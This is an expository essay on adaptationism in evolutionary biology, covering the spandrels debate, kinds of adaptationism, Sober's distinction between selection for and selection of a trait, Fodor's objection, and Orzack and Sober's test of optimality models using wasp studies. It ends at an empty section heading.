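# Adaptationism after the Spandrels Debate: Telling What Was Selected For from What Was Merely Produced

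## Decide which adaptationist claim is at issue

Adaptationism is a family of views that give natural selection a special place in the study of evolution. Natural selection happens when organisms differ in a heritable trait and the difference causes some to leave more offspring, so the advantageous variant becomes more common. Fitness is an organism's expected success in surviving and reproducing. An adaptation is a trait that is present because it helped earlier bearers survive or reproduce.

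Populations also change through genetic drift, which is chance change in the frequency of variants. Drift can eliminate even useful variants. A new mutation with a selective advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* probability of becoming established, so one with a 1% advantage is lost about 98% of the time. Constraint is anything in heredity, development or physics that limits which variants are available to selection. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is a common source of constraint because selection on one of those traits also alters the others. A byproduct is a trait that is present because it comes with something else, not because of any benefit of its own.

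The evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979) gave byproducts their other name, spandrels, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The paper begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose central dome rests on rounded arches. Any such dome leaves a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, where two arches meet. Mosaicists filled each spandrel at St Mark's with an evangelist and a figure of a biblical river, and the pictures fit so well that a visitor might wrongly suppose the spaces exist to hold them.

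Gould and Lewontin charged that biologists make the visitor's mistake about organisms. Biologists split an organism into traits and look for the purpose of each, although some "traits" are not units, such as the human chin, which forms where two growth fields of the jaw interact. When one adaptive story fails, they replace it with another. For example, they first explained the zigzag shell edges of some clams as strengthening the shell, and later as a sieve. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer story might be right and agreed that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected that biologists so rarely considered drift or constraint.

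### Three claims, and why none entails another

The biologists under attack held different views, which Godfrey-Smith (2001) sorted into three claims in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection alone predicts and explains most evolutionary outcomes. Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that apparent design, such as the eye's intricate fitness for seeing, is biology's central problem and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to begin studying a trait by looking for good design.

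Godfrey-Smith holds that all eight combinations of yes and no answers to the three claims are consistent. His main example is the zoologist Richard Dawkins. According to the neutral theory of the geneticist Motoo Kimura, most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift. If Kimura is right, the empirical claim is false for molecules. Dawkins can accept this because neutral changes play no direct part in explaining eyes or wings. Even if selection accounted for only 1% of molecular change, that could be the 1% he cares about. Dawkins wrote that non-adaptive change may matter, "but only in the boring parts of evolution".

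Godfrey-Smith offers this reading as a conjecture, and adds that Dawkins does not always keep to it. Dawkins also writes of the "sheer hugeness" of apparent design, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett warns that biologists who think they have found bad design in nature have repeatedly had to withdraw the claim. Those remarks concern how much of the living world selection has shaped, so anyone who makes them still has to answer the evidence about drift and constraint.

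Conversely, a biologist could just as coherently think that selection causes nearly everything and still deny that apparent design is *the* problem of biology. Diversity is one rival, and in *Adaptation*, Lewontin (1978) took Darwin's theory to explain both diversity and fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* notes that many systematists, who classify species and reconstruct their relationships, regard the history of life as the central subject.

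The methodological claim is also independent of the other two. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George C. Williams argued for selection as an explanation, yet called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only when they really need it. A biologist who follows that advice rules out simpler explanations before considering selection, which is roughly the reverse of methodological adaptationism. Godfrey-Smith says only that Williams "perhaps" fits this description, and the caution seems right, because in practice Williams asked for little more than enough precision, economy and efficiency in a trait to rule out chance. Conversely, a researcher may doubt that selection dominates and still begin by working out the best possible design, because how a real organism falls short of it may reveal which constraint to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia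 says that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr accepted the explanatory and methodological claims but rejected the empirical one.

The claims are logically independent, but one can still lend another some support. If selection does explain most traits, it is sensible to look for selection first, and repeated success with that method would be some evidence for the empirical claim. This is why Gould and Lewontin attacked the method and the empirical claim together. It is much harder to see how the frequency of selection could show that apparent design is the question that matters most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most adaptationists accept all three claims, so the differences are easy to miss until someone attacks one claim and an adaptationist responds by defending another.

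### Evidence for the empirical claim

Almost everyone grants that selection played some part in the evolution of most visible traits, so showing this for one more trait settles little. The evidence has to show how well selection predicts the outcome compared with drift, constraint and history. In 1994, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed to find this out by testing selection-only models one trait at a time, and Godfrey-Smith accepts a version of that plan.

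Godfrey-Smith also recommends comparing species. If species A is more closely related to B but lives more like C, and A resembles C in some trait, then way of life has outweighed ancestry. Counting how often this happens would indicate how readily selection overcomes history. Adaptationists like to cite convergent evolution, in which distant relatives with similar ways of life come to look alike. These are good cases, but collecting only convergences leaves out the cases in which ancestry outweighed way of life.

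Two cautions apply to any such comparison. First, "the power of selection" means the power of variation and selection together. Suppose a gene has one good effect and one harmful effect. A second gene that suppressed the harm would spread if it appeared, but its usefulness would not make the required mutation more likely. Second, biologists tend to choose traits for this kind of study because the traits already look functional. A high success rate for foraging behaviour therefore supports a claim about foraging behaviour, but not one about DNA sequences or body plans.

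### Evidence for the explanatory claim

No survey of traits could establish that one question is more important than another. Eyes strike people as more remarkable than toenails, but toenails are just as real and also have an evolutionary history, so importance seems to depend on who is judging. Kimura similarly objected to people who dismissed neutral changes as evolutionary "noise", arguing that a true theory of them has scientific value whether or not they bear on adaptation.

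Dawkins and Dennett reply that apparent design is objectively special. Dawkins argues that before Darwin, only apparent design could rationally support a religious view of nature, so the theory of natural selection underlies a secular view of the world as well as a branch of biology. Dennett argues more broadly that selection lets people do without "skyhooks", his word for miraculous interventions that explain design, purpose or meaning. Religious explanations are only one kind of skyhook.

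Godfrey-Smith accepts much of this but denies that it bears on biology. Selection may be especially important to a philosopher asking how Darwin affected the design argument for God's existence. But that does not give selection more causal power in an evolving population, and a correct account of how selection interacts with development should not depend on its use in theology. On his view, the explanatory claim has more philosophical than biological roots.

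This seems a strong answer to Dawkins and Dennett, whose defence rests on what selection means for culture at large, but it is weaker against arguments from inside biology. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has suggested that developmental biologists and physiologists may need the explanatory claim to construct sensible explanations at all. Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* reconstructs another such argument, from Darwin: related species share a basic structure because they inherited it, what they inherited consists of former adaptations, and so adaptation is the "higher law". The middle step is at least partly factual, and if much shared structure arose through drift or as a byproduct, Darwin loses his reason for ranking adaptation higher. So evidence can bear on some defences of the explanatory claim, though probably not on the bare conviction that biology is about design.

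The kind of adaptationism at issue matters in practice. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, Downes (2015) finds that evolutionary psychologists' adaptationism is closest to the explanatory kind, and argues that this makes it a poor organising principle for research on human behaviour.

### Evidence for the method

Dennett claims that adaptationist thinking "is not optional". Godfrey-Smith compares this with Kant's confidence that nobody would ever explain even a blade of grass by natural laws without design. Darwin proved Kant wrong less than seventy years later. If the method is optional, it needs support from either the empirical claim or a record of results.

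Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, pointed to past successes. Mayr wrote that asking what an organ is for had been the basis of "every advance in physiology", and that without this question biologists would probably still not know the functions of the thymus, spleen, pituitary and pineal. This is a reasonable type of argument, even if "every" is weakened to "many", but its examples are less suitable than they seem. Physiologists discovered what the thymus does in a living body, which is its current use. Gould and Lewontin's main charge was that biologists confuse a trait's current use with the reason it evolved, and success in finding current uses does not show that the method is reliable for finding why traits evolved.

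Their other charge was that the method encourages ad hoc rescues of failed hypotheses. They described a study in which David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. In the first trial, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less fiercely, their mates. The attacks declined in the later trials. Barash concluded that males guard against cuckoldry while it can still happen. But perhaps the males had come to recognise the dummy. Barash could have checked this by showing it to other males for the first time after laying. When a second team repeated the study on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that replacement females were scarcer in that species, which would make both results consistent with evolutionary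 theory.

One case that critics picked cannot show how common the habit is. The scarcity hypothesis is legitimate in itself, since someone could test it by counting the females, but it becomes an ad hoc rescue if nobody does.

Lloyd (2015), in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions*, traces the trouble to the question researchers start from. "What is the function of this trait?" can be answered only in the form "its function is F", whereas "What evolutionary factors account for the form and distribution of this trait?" can also be answered with drift, shared ancestry, pleiotropy or byproducts. Researchers who ask the function question tend to treat "byproduct" as a null hypothesis, left over when every functional explanation has failed, so they don't recognise evidence for it.

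Lloyd's main example is the female orgasm. The anthropologist Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that it is a byproduct of selection on the male orgasm, much as male nipples exist because females need nipples and the sexes share an early body plan. The hypothesis has evidence of its own. The tissues involved have the same embryological origin in both sexes, only about 20% of women reliably have orgasms with intercourse, and a study of more than 8,000 women found no genetic correlation between orgasm and number of offspring. Lloyd has defended this account for decades and is not neutral about it. The methodological point holds even if the account is wrong, because Paul Andrews and colleagues, writing in favour of adaptationism, conceded that the byproduct conclusion might be correct but still required its defenders to reach it by testing and rejecting adaptive hypotheses.

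Continuing to look for adaptive explanations is sometimes productive. Biologists could have stopped at camouflage when they explained why glass frogs are green, but someone looked further and found that these frogs, unlike ordinary tree frogs, also match the surrounding leaves in infrared light, and that their range coincides with that of pit vipers, which hunt by infrared. Lloyd gives this example too, and admits that neither starting question comes with a rule for when to stop looking.

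Lloyd's alternative is closer to Godfrey-Smith's third claim than the criticism suggests, since researchers who ask about evolutionary factors also usually check for a function first. Lloyd rejects Mayr's further rule that a biologist may turn to chance "only after all attempts" at a selective explanation have failed. A biologist can follow the advice to test adaptation first, which concerns the order of work, and still reject Mayr's rule, which concerns what counts as evidence. Bausman (2022) gives a related reply in *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, arguing that Lloyd's general criticism is an artefact of too thin a framework, which needs a way to represent the order in which researchers take up the possible factors.

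### Seven kinds, or one

Tim Lewens listed seven kinds of adaptationism in 2008, mostly by dividing Godfrey-Smith's. He splits the empirical claim into pan-selectionism (the fittest available variants generally win), good designism (evolution tends to produce well-designed organisms) and gradualism (adaptations always come from selection on small variations). He splits the methodological claim into a weak form, on which researchers will probably miss adaptations unless they start by assuming that all traits are adaptations, and a strong form, on which they also need that assumption to identify non-adaptations. He leaves the explanatory claim undivided and adds epistemological optimism, the view that biologists can gather enough evidence to support hypotheses about function and origin.

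The empirical claims of pan-selectionism and good design are worth keeping separate. Lewens imagines an animal that runs on its hind legs, for which long hind limbs and short forelimbs would be best. Its development ties the two lengths together, so it can have only four long limbs or four short ones. Selection favors four long limbs, the fittest available variant, even though the long forelimbs get in the way. Evidence for pan-selectionism is therefore not by itself evidence for good design. Optimism about evidence is a separate matter, since a believer in drift needs it as much as an adaptationist does, as both Lewens and Novick say.

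Novick argues instead that there is only one kind of adaptationism. Novick agrees that the empirical, explanatory and methodological claims are logically independent, but holds that the arguments people give for the empirical and methodological claims depend on the explanatory one. Suppose a population is divided into partly separate groups, and drift carries one group through a stage of lower fitness to a better variant, which migration and selection then spread everywhere. A selection-only model correctly predicts that this variant will win, but it would predict the same winner in a single mixed population that already contained all the variants. Selection therefore explains why this variant won out over the others available, but not how it became available.

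If an adaptationist stops at the modest answer, structuralists, who explain the forms of organisms by the rules of development and not by function, can accept it too. Novick thinks a claim that adaptationism's traditional opponents can accept does not deserve the name. If the adaptationist instead insists that selection has explained the trait without qualification, they treat the question about availability as secondary, and explanatory adaptationism consists of such a ranking of questions. The method faces the same choice, since looking for adaptations is the best starting point for biology only if biology should be looking for adaptations.

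Much of Novick's argument depends on who counts as an adaptationist, and Novick openly describes it as a "No True Scotsman". A reader who wants to know whether selection predicts limb length can test the modest empirical claim, whatever it is called. The argument does expose a common slide from "selection predicts the outcome" to "selection explains the trait". Novick also thinks that the explanatory claim is indefensible and that every kind of adaptationism therefore fails, but argues for this elsewhere. Boucher (2025), whom Novick cites as a critic of that conclusion, regards such commitments as stances, which are clusters of values and goals rather than beliefs about facts. If that is right, a lack of factual proof does little to undermine them.

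### Placing a claim

Godfrey-Smith's three categories, with the divisions that Lewens and Lloyd make necessary, give a workable routine.

1. Check whether the claim concerns one trait or evolution in general. "*Tyrannosaurus* had tiny front legs because tiny ones helped it" may be true or false whichever general claim is correct, and it needs evidence about those legs.
2. For a general claim, ask what discovery would make its defender give it up. A survey in which drift or constraint predicted most outcomes better would sink an empirical claim. Someone who finds the survey beside the point is making the explanatory claim, and someone who would change course only if another starting point gave better results is making the methodological one.
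3. If the claim is empirical, write down which traits it covers and which alternatives it compares them with. "Fitter than the available variants" and "well designed" need different evidence.
4. If it is methodological, find out whether it says only what to test first, or also forbids other explanations until every adaptive one has failed.
5. Compare the claim with the reasons offered for it. The intricacy of the eye is a reason to find apparent design important, and it gives no estimate of how many traits selection explains.

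## Separate what was selected for from what came with it

The claim that *Tyrannosaurus* had tiny front legs because they helped it is a claim about causes. Animals with tiny front legs may have left more offspring than others, but that would also be true if short legs came with something else that helped, such as a bigger head. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave biologists terms for this difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and illustrated it with a child's toy.

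Platforms divide the toy into levels, and the holes in each platform are smaller than those in the one above. The balls inside come in several sizes, each with its own colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the balls there are green, but they got through the holes because they are small.

### Two definitions

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of it. There is selection for a trait T in a population when having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, compared with the alternatives to T in that population. There is selection of T when individuals with T have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, whether or not T causes the difference. In the toy, there is selection of both small balls and green balls, but selection for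 smallness only.

The second definition concerns only which individuals do better, so it doesn't matter how we describe them. If the small balls reach the bottom, and the small balls are the green balls, then the green balls reach the bottom. Philosophers call such a context transparent. "Selection for T" is opaque: replacing T with another trait that belongs to exactly the same individuals can make a true statement false, because the definition is about what having T *causes*. A ball falls through the holes because it is small, not because it is green, even if no ball in the toy ever has one trait without the other. Even a complete record of which individuals succeeded is therefore not enough to tell which of two inseparable traits was responsible.

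The toy leaves out reproduction, and Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that it makes selection look like a filter. Suppose five male and five female birds settle on an island with plenty of food, and one pair can metabolise food twice as fast as the others, which gives it more time to breed. Every bird survives and has young, but the fast pair's descendants make up a growing share of the population, so there is selection for fast metabolism. In one of Luque's computer animations, a blue ball makes two copies of itself each generation and a red ball makes one. No ball dies, yet by the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. Luque's objection to the toy is fair, but Sober's definitions require only that some individuals do better than others, not that any die.

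### Find cases where the traits come apart

The definitions suggest that a researcher should first list the traits that occur together in the successful individuals. The next step is to find individuals that have one trait without the other, or produce them by experiment, and compare how well they do with everything else kept as similar as possible. If we drop a small red ball and a large green one into the toy, the small red ball falls to the bottom and the large green one stays up.

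When biologists can't do the experiment, they have to reason about what would have happened. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, discusses the polar bear's thick coat, which is both warm and heavy. A warm coat would have spread even if it had been light, but a heavy coat would not have spread unless it was also warm. So there was selection for warmth, and weight came with it. This answer is convincing because people already know how heat loss affects an animal in the Arctic. The same kind of reasoning works for the toy, since anyone who looks at the holes can see that they sort by size, without having to test a small red ball.

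Luque notes that biologists also have statistical methods for separating direct selection on a trait from indirect selection through correlated traits. These methods need some individuals in which the traits do not vary together, and they can mislead if the real cause is a trait that nobody measured. Experiments on living animals are also limited because they measure selection now, not when the trait spread.

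### How a harmful trait can spread

Sober has a numerical example in which the accompanying trait does damage. Zebras are either fast or slow, and either resistant or vulnerable to a disease. Their fitnesses are:

| | Resistant | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | 2 | 1 |

A resistant zebra has higher fitness than a vulnerable one of the same speed (4 against 3 if fast, 2 against 1 if slow). But suppose that pleiotropy ties the traits together, so that one variant of a gene makes zebras fast and vulnerable (fitness 3) and the other makes them slow and resistant (fitness 2). If the two types start in equal numbers and offspring inherit their parents' combination, 60% of the next generation will be vulnerable, and about 98% will be after ten generations. There is selection of vulnerable zebras because there is selection for speed.

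Vulnerability can spread even if its link with speed is imperfect. Let *a* be the proportion of vulnerable zebras that are fast, and *b* the proportion of resistant zebras that are fast. The average fitness of vulnerable zebras is 3*a* + 1(1 − *a*) = 1 + 2*a*, and that of resistant zebras is 4*b* + 2(1 − *b*) = 2 + 2*b*. Vulnerability therefore spreads whenever *a* − *b* is more than one half. If 90% of the vulnerable zebras are fast and only 30% of the resistant ones are, the averages are 2.8 and 2.6, so vulnerability spreads despite being harmful. If the disease disappeared, vulnerability would become neutral, and any positive correlation with speed would make it spread.

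Selection of a trait can thus occur without selection for it, as when vulnerability spreads, and a trait can decline even though having it helps, as resistance does. Fruit flies have a real trade-off that could work this way. In 1981 Rose and Charlesworth reported that females that laid many eggs early in life tended to lay fewer when older. A biologist who asked what the late decline was good for would be making the mistake that Gould and Lewontin described.

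### The frog and the fly

Colour, weight and vulnerability to disease merely accompany whatever causes success. A frog snapping at a fly is a harder case because several descriptions of what it catches pick out real causes of its success.

According to teleological theories of mental representation, what an animal's inner state represents depends on evolutionary history. Roughly, the state represents flies if there was selection for producing it when flies were present. Leopard frogs strike at small dark things that move past at the right speed, and they can't tell a fly from a pellet. Where frogs evolved, those things were usually flies (philosophers ignore the frog's other prey to keep the example simple), and flies are food. The indeterminacy problem is whether there was selection for catching small dark moving things, for catching flies, or for catching food.

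Many philosophers tried to solve this problem with Sober's test. If the dark things had been pellets and not flies, the snapping mechanism would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. The connection with flies therefore seems more robust than the connection with dark things, and Kim Sterelny concluded that frogs represent flies. But Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro used the same sort of argument to conclude that frogs represent food, because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect something else that was.

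Goode and Griffiths showed in 1995 that anyone who always takes the most robust description must conclude that the frog represents a "fitness-enhancing thing". If food had not improved fitness, there would have been no selection for catching it, and frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did improve fitness. Artiga adds that the same argument would, absurdly, give this one content to every evolved representation in every animal.

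Goode and Griffiths blamed the absurdity on comparing properties at different levels of explanation. If a toy sorts balls by reflected light and lets only red ones through, it would be silly to ask whether it selects for redness *or* for colour, since redness is the colour it selects. In the same way, they argued, warmth competes with weight as an explanation of the polar bear's coat, but not with being fitness-enhancing, because warmth is how the coat enhances fitness. They concluded that there is no single correct description of the frog's case. A population geneticist can speak of fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist of flies and a neuroanatomist of moving dark dots. They called this indeterminacy genuine but "harmless".

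Artiga thinks that both sides misuse Sober's test. The test can't be applied to red and coloured, because a ball can't be red without being coloured. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, and can enhance fitness without being warm. Something can also be a fly, food or a dark moving thing without being the other two. So any problem with applying Sober's test to the frog isn't that these properties are related in the way red and coloured are.

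Artiga's own diagnosis is that Sober's distinction separates causes from non-causes but doesn't determine which of several causes should be the content of the frog's state. In the toy, changing the colour of a small ball and nothing else gives the same result. In the frog's case, any such change would alter the result. If flies had not been nutritious, or had not looked like dark moving dots, frogs would have died out or evolved a different snapping mechanism, so all the candidates were causes.

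Artiga also argues that the appeal to robustness makes the answer depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose flies are nutritious because of certain proteins. If flies had lacked those proteins, frogs would have switched to other prey only if the other animals with the proteins were safe to eat and slow enough to catch. It would be very odd if what a frog represents today depended on how fast some other insect could fly.

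This last argument seems right, and so does the diagnosis, at least for flies, food and dark moving things. "Fitness-enhancing" is a more doubtful candidate, as Artiga acknowledges, because philosophers disagree about what kind of property fitness is. Luque reports Sober's view that an organism's overall fitness causes nothing itself but summarises the traits that do, much as life expectancy summarises the many things that affect how long someone lives. If the same holds for the fitness value of prey, "fitness-enhancing thing" is ruled out because it is a summary, and the other three descriptions remain.

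Those three belong to a single causal chain. A dark moving dot triggers the strike, the strike brings in a fly, the fly provides food, and the well-fed frog leaves more offspring. The thumping of a heart, by contrast, accompanies the pumping of blood but does nothing for survival. Sober's distinction excludes the thumping but doesn't rank the steps in the frog's chain, so someone who says what the snapping was selected for should also say which step they mean. The choice matters when the environment changes. A frog surrounded by moving pellets will keep snapping, which we would predict from "it catches dark moving things" but not from "it catches food."

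### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues more radically that there is very likely no such thing as selection for a trait. Beliefs and intentions are opaque too. Suppose Granny breeds zinnias to sell at market, and the flowers that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor asks what could make it true that frogs were selected for one trait and not for another that came with it.

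The argument has three steps.

1. To explain which traits organisms have, the theory of natural selection needs the notion of selection for a trait, which is opaque.
2. If two traits always occur together, which of them there was selection for depends on what would have happened had they come apart. Only the intentions of a selecting agent, or laws about the relative fitness of traits, could settle that.
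3. There is no agent, and there are probably no such laws. Being green helps an animal on a green background and may hurt it elsewhere. Fodor sees nothing to choose between "being big is better for fitness" and "being small is better for fitness", since the world is full of both big and small creatures.

Fodor accepts that biologists can explain traits, but he thinks their explanations are historical narratives, like the story that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge. That story may be true even though no law connects mud with defeat.

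Sober replies that causal facts determine which traits were selected for. "Selection for T" means that having T caused better survival and reproduction, so Fodor's argument implies that such causal claims are never true. But biologists often have what they consider excellent evidence that DDT resistance helped agricultural pests survive, or that dark coloration helped moths. Sober takes this implication of Fodor's argument to refute its premises.

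The second step is the weakest. Fodor discusses a version of the toy with round and square pebbles, and accepts that its mechanism makes it sort by shape and not by colour. That mechanism is a third option besides a mind or a law of selection, and Sober asks why nature should not contain such mechanisms too. Fodor points out that the toy, unlike natural selection, involves no competition and would work with a single pebble. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that organisms lack such mechanisms. A bird that overlooks a dark moth on dark bark is responding to the moth's colour, just as the toy sorts pebbles by their shape.

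Sober also argues that there are laws of selection. "Big is better than small" fails as a law because it leaves out the environment, in which Sober includes the weather, other species and the organism's other traits. The geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio specifies the relevant conditions. If mating is random and sons and daughters require equal resources to rear, there will be selection for producing equal numbers of each and against producing more daughters.

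If most parents have four sons and six daughters, the next generation contains 40 males for every 60 females. Every child has one father and one mother, so if those 100 animals have *N* children between them, each male has *N*/40 on average and each female *N*/60. A typical parent can expect 4*N*/40 + 6*N*/60 = 0.200*N* grandchildren. A rare parent with five of each can expect 5*N*/40 + 5*N*/60 = 0.208*N*, about 4% more. This calculation doesn't refer to any particular species, and we can use it to work out what would happen in populations that have never existed. Biologists call it a model, but Sober argues that it does everything Fodor wanted from a law.

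Fodor also compares selection to getting rich, which he says people do in so many ways that there can be no theory of getting rich as such. Sober agrees that the causes of selection for different traits have little in common, but thinks a theory can have many "source laws", each describing one kind of situation that produces selection. "Consequence laws" describe what selection does to a population, whatever caused it. Physics has the same structure. Gravity and electricity have different source laws, but both kinds of force obey *F* = *ma*.

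Consequence laws also undermine Fodor's first step, because they can explain a change using only "selection of". In one simple model, an altruist loses fitness *c* and its partner gains fitness *b*. Altruism will probably increase when *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist minus the probability that a selfish individual's partner is one. The rule uses the average fitnesses of altruistic and selfish individuals and does not specify which trait produced the difference.

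Sober's argument is stronger, but Fodor's examples show how hard it can be to find the causal facts. Small mammals outlasted the large dinosaurs, perhaps because their size let them steal eggs, or perhaps because they could tolerate a change of climate after a meteor struck. Their size may also have affected how well they tolerated it. Fodor is right that natural selection, unlike a scientist in a laboratory, can't control for confounding variables, which is why harmful traits can spread along with useful ones. One of two correlated traits may still have been the cause, but researchers have to control for the other afterwards to find out, and for extinct animals this may be impossible.

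### Which features count

Tim Lewens argued in 2009 that no principled rule says which features of an organism count as contributors to its fitness. The dark moth, for example, survived because it was dark, because it matched the bark, and because it happened to settle on that tree and not on the pale one next to it. If every such detail counts, nearly every death and survival has a cause in some feature of the animal, and little remains for drift to explain. Counting only some details requires someone to choose which ones.

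That choice is not entirely arbitrary. Selection can't make a feature more common unless offspring tend to inherit it, which rules out where the moth settled that morning, though not an inherited preference for dark trees. Sober's definition also compares a trait with alternatives in the same population, which rules out any feature that every moth shares. Both "dark" and "matches the bark" meet these conditions, but they describe the same success in different ways, much as "fly" and "food" do for the frog. Lewens's objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of the traits that selection favoured in a population, but much less of a problem for anyone comparing two named traits that can occur separately, such as a zebra's speed and its vulnerability to disease.

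## Test whether selection alone explains a trait

Evidence that there was selection for speed in zebras would not show that selection alone explains how fast zebras are. Drift may have eliminated the fastest variant, or heredity may have kept it from spreading. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, separate three propositions about a trait T in a population:

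- U (for ubiquitous): natural selection played some role in T's evolution.
- I (for important): natural selection was an important cause of T's evolution.
- O (for optimal): natural selection is enough to explain T's evolution, and T is locally optimal.

O entails I, and I entails U, but neither converse holds. "Locally optimal" means fitter than the alternatives within the population's reach. Elephants might do very well if they could fly away from predators, but flight is not within their reach, so its absence doesn't count against the local optimality of any trait they have. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the claim that O is true of most traits above the molecular level, a precise version of empirical adaptationism.

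### What separates U, I and O

Their first illustration is a gene with two variants, A and a. Organisms with at least one copy of A have fitness 1, and the rest have fitness 1 − *s*. Drift is stronger in small populations, so the importance of selection depends on 2*Ns*, where *N* is the effective population size (the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one). If 2*Ns* is far below 1, the variants behave almost as if they were neutral. With *N* = 1,000:

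| Advantage *s* | 2*Ns* | Chance that one new copy of A takes over, compared with no selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.02 | about 1% higher | U only |
| 0.0005 | 1 | about twice as high | I but not O |
| 0.01 | 20 | about 40 times as high | I holds |

In the first case, a biologist can predict the population's average trait accurately without considering selection. In the second, the prediction has to include both selection and drift. In the third, selection usually decides the outcome once A is fairly common, but drift will probably eliminate a single new copy.

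O can also be false when selection is strong. Suppose a population is so large that drift is negligible, and heterozygotes, which have one copy of each variant, are the fittest. When two heterozygotes mate, on average half of their offspring have two copies of the same variant, so heredity prevents the fittest trait from spreading to everyone, and O is false. I is still true, because predicting the average trait requires taking selection into account. The human sickle-cell gene works this way in parts of Africa, where one copy protects against malaria and two cause disease.

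Adaptationists often reply that new mutations eventually remove such obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an empirical question, since the environment has to stay stable long enough for them to do so.

### The test, step by step

1. Build a censored model, which is Orzack and Sober's name for a model in which selection is the only evolutionary force. Optimality models are of this kind: a biologist lists the available variants, works out the fitness of each and predicts that the fittest will prevail. The model can still take fixed background facts for granted, such as a wasp's need to fly.
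2. Compare the model's numerical prediction with the data, using a statistical standard chosen beforehand. Without one, people see what they like. Of the same set of wasp sex ratios, one pair of biologists wrote that they met the predictions with "incredible precision", and another biologist wrote that there was "a great deal of scatter".
3. Measure individuals repeatedly and check whether they all fit the prediction equally well.

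The third step is the least obvious. Suppose a model predicts that wasps dig 60% of their nests and take over 40% from other wasps. A population could match this because every female digs 60% of the time, or because 60% of females always dig and the rest never do. In the second case, selection may explain the overall mix, but something else, such as inheritance, explains why one female digs and her neighbour doesn't. Orzack and Sober accept O only in the first case.

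| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The numbers match and individuals fit equally well | U, I and O |
| The numbers match, but individuals differ or nobody compared them | U and I |
| Only the predicted direction or trend matches | U and I |
| Neither the numbers nor the trend matches | U at most |

When a model fails, its defenders often say that the trait is still optimal and that they had misunderstood the constraints. Orzack and Sober allow a revised model only if there are independent grounds for the new constraints and individuals fit the revised prediction equally well. Otherwise any variation would be compatible with optimality.

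### Two sets of studies that qualify

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that could distinguish I from O. Most of the others compared a predicted trend with a population average, and that comparison can support I at best.

One set concerns the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug, and makes about 12 such choices in her six-week life. She stocks the nest with katydids and will probably lay an egg there unless another female drives her out. Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and Alan Grafen modelled the best mix of digging and entering. In New Hampshire the observed mix was close to the predicted one (chi-squared 0.608, 1 degree of freedom). If the model were exactly right, chance would produce a mismatch at least that large about 44% of the time. Individual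 females also did not differ significantly in their mixes, so Orzack and Sober conclude that O is reasonable for this population. Brockmann, Dawkins and Grafen could not reconcile their model with data from Michigan.

The New Hampshire result is good evidence, but each female made only 12 choices. A female with a 60% chance of digging and one with a 40% chance would differ by only 2.4 digs on average, while chance typically shifts each count by about 1.7. Comparing many females at once is more sensitive than comparing two. Even so, Orzack and Sober warn that small samples favour the optimality model, because real differences between individuals go unnoticed.

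The other set, by Orzack and colleagues, concerns the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in fly pupae. Fisher's argument for equal numbers of sons and daughters depends on random mating, but these wasps often mate where they emerge. If only one mother has laid there, her sons compete with each other to mate with their sisters, so she does best with very few sons. If several mothers have laid there, sons can also mate with other females' daughters, so a mother does better with more sons.

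The researchers took 12 strains, each descended from a single female, and measured the sex ratios that females produced when alone, when laying in a host that another wasp had already used, and when laying alongside different numbers of other females. Most strains followed the predicted trends. For females laying alongside others, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the observed and optimal sex ratios and checked whether its 95% confidence interval included 0.95. They could not use 1, because the interval around an imperfect correlation never reaches it. No strain met this standard, and the strains differed significantly in how well they fitted the optimal ratios. The results therefore support I and not O.

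The usual models predict that a lone female will have no sons, so a single son makes chi-squared infinite in a standard goodness-of-fit test. Rank correlation is a less strict test because it compares only the order of the sex ratios, not their sizes, but the strains still failed it. Orzack and Sober think that genetics probably prevented each wasp from reaching the optimum, but they call this unproven.

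Fig wasps show a similar pattern. According to Millstein's review of Orzack and Sober's 2001 edited collection *Adaptationism and Optimality*, Edward Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West found that sex ratios usually followed the predicted trends but seldom matched the predicted numbers. They argued that researchers must also test a model's assumptions before interpreting either result.

### The tally that nobody carried out

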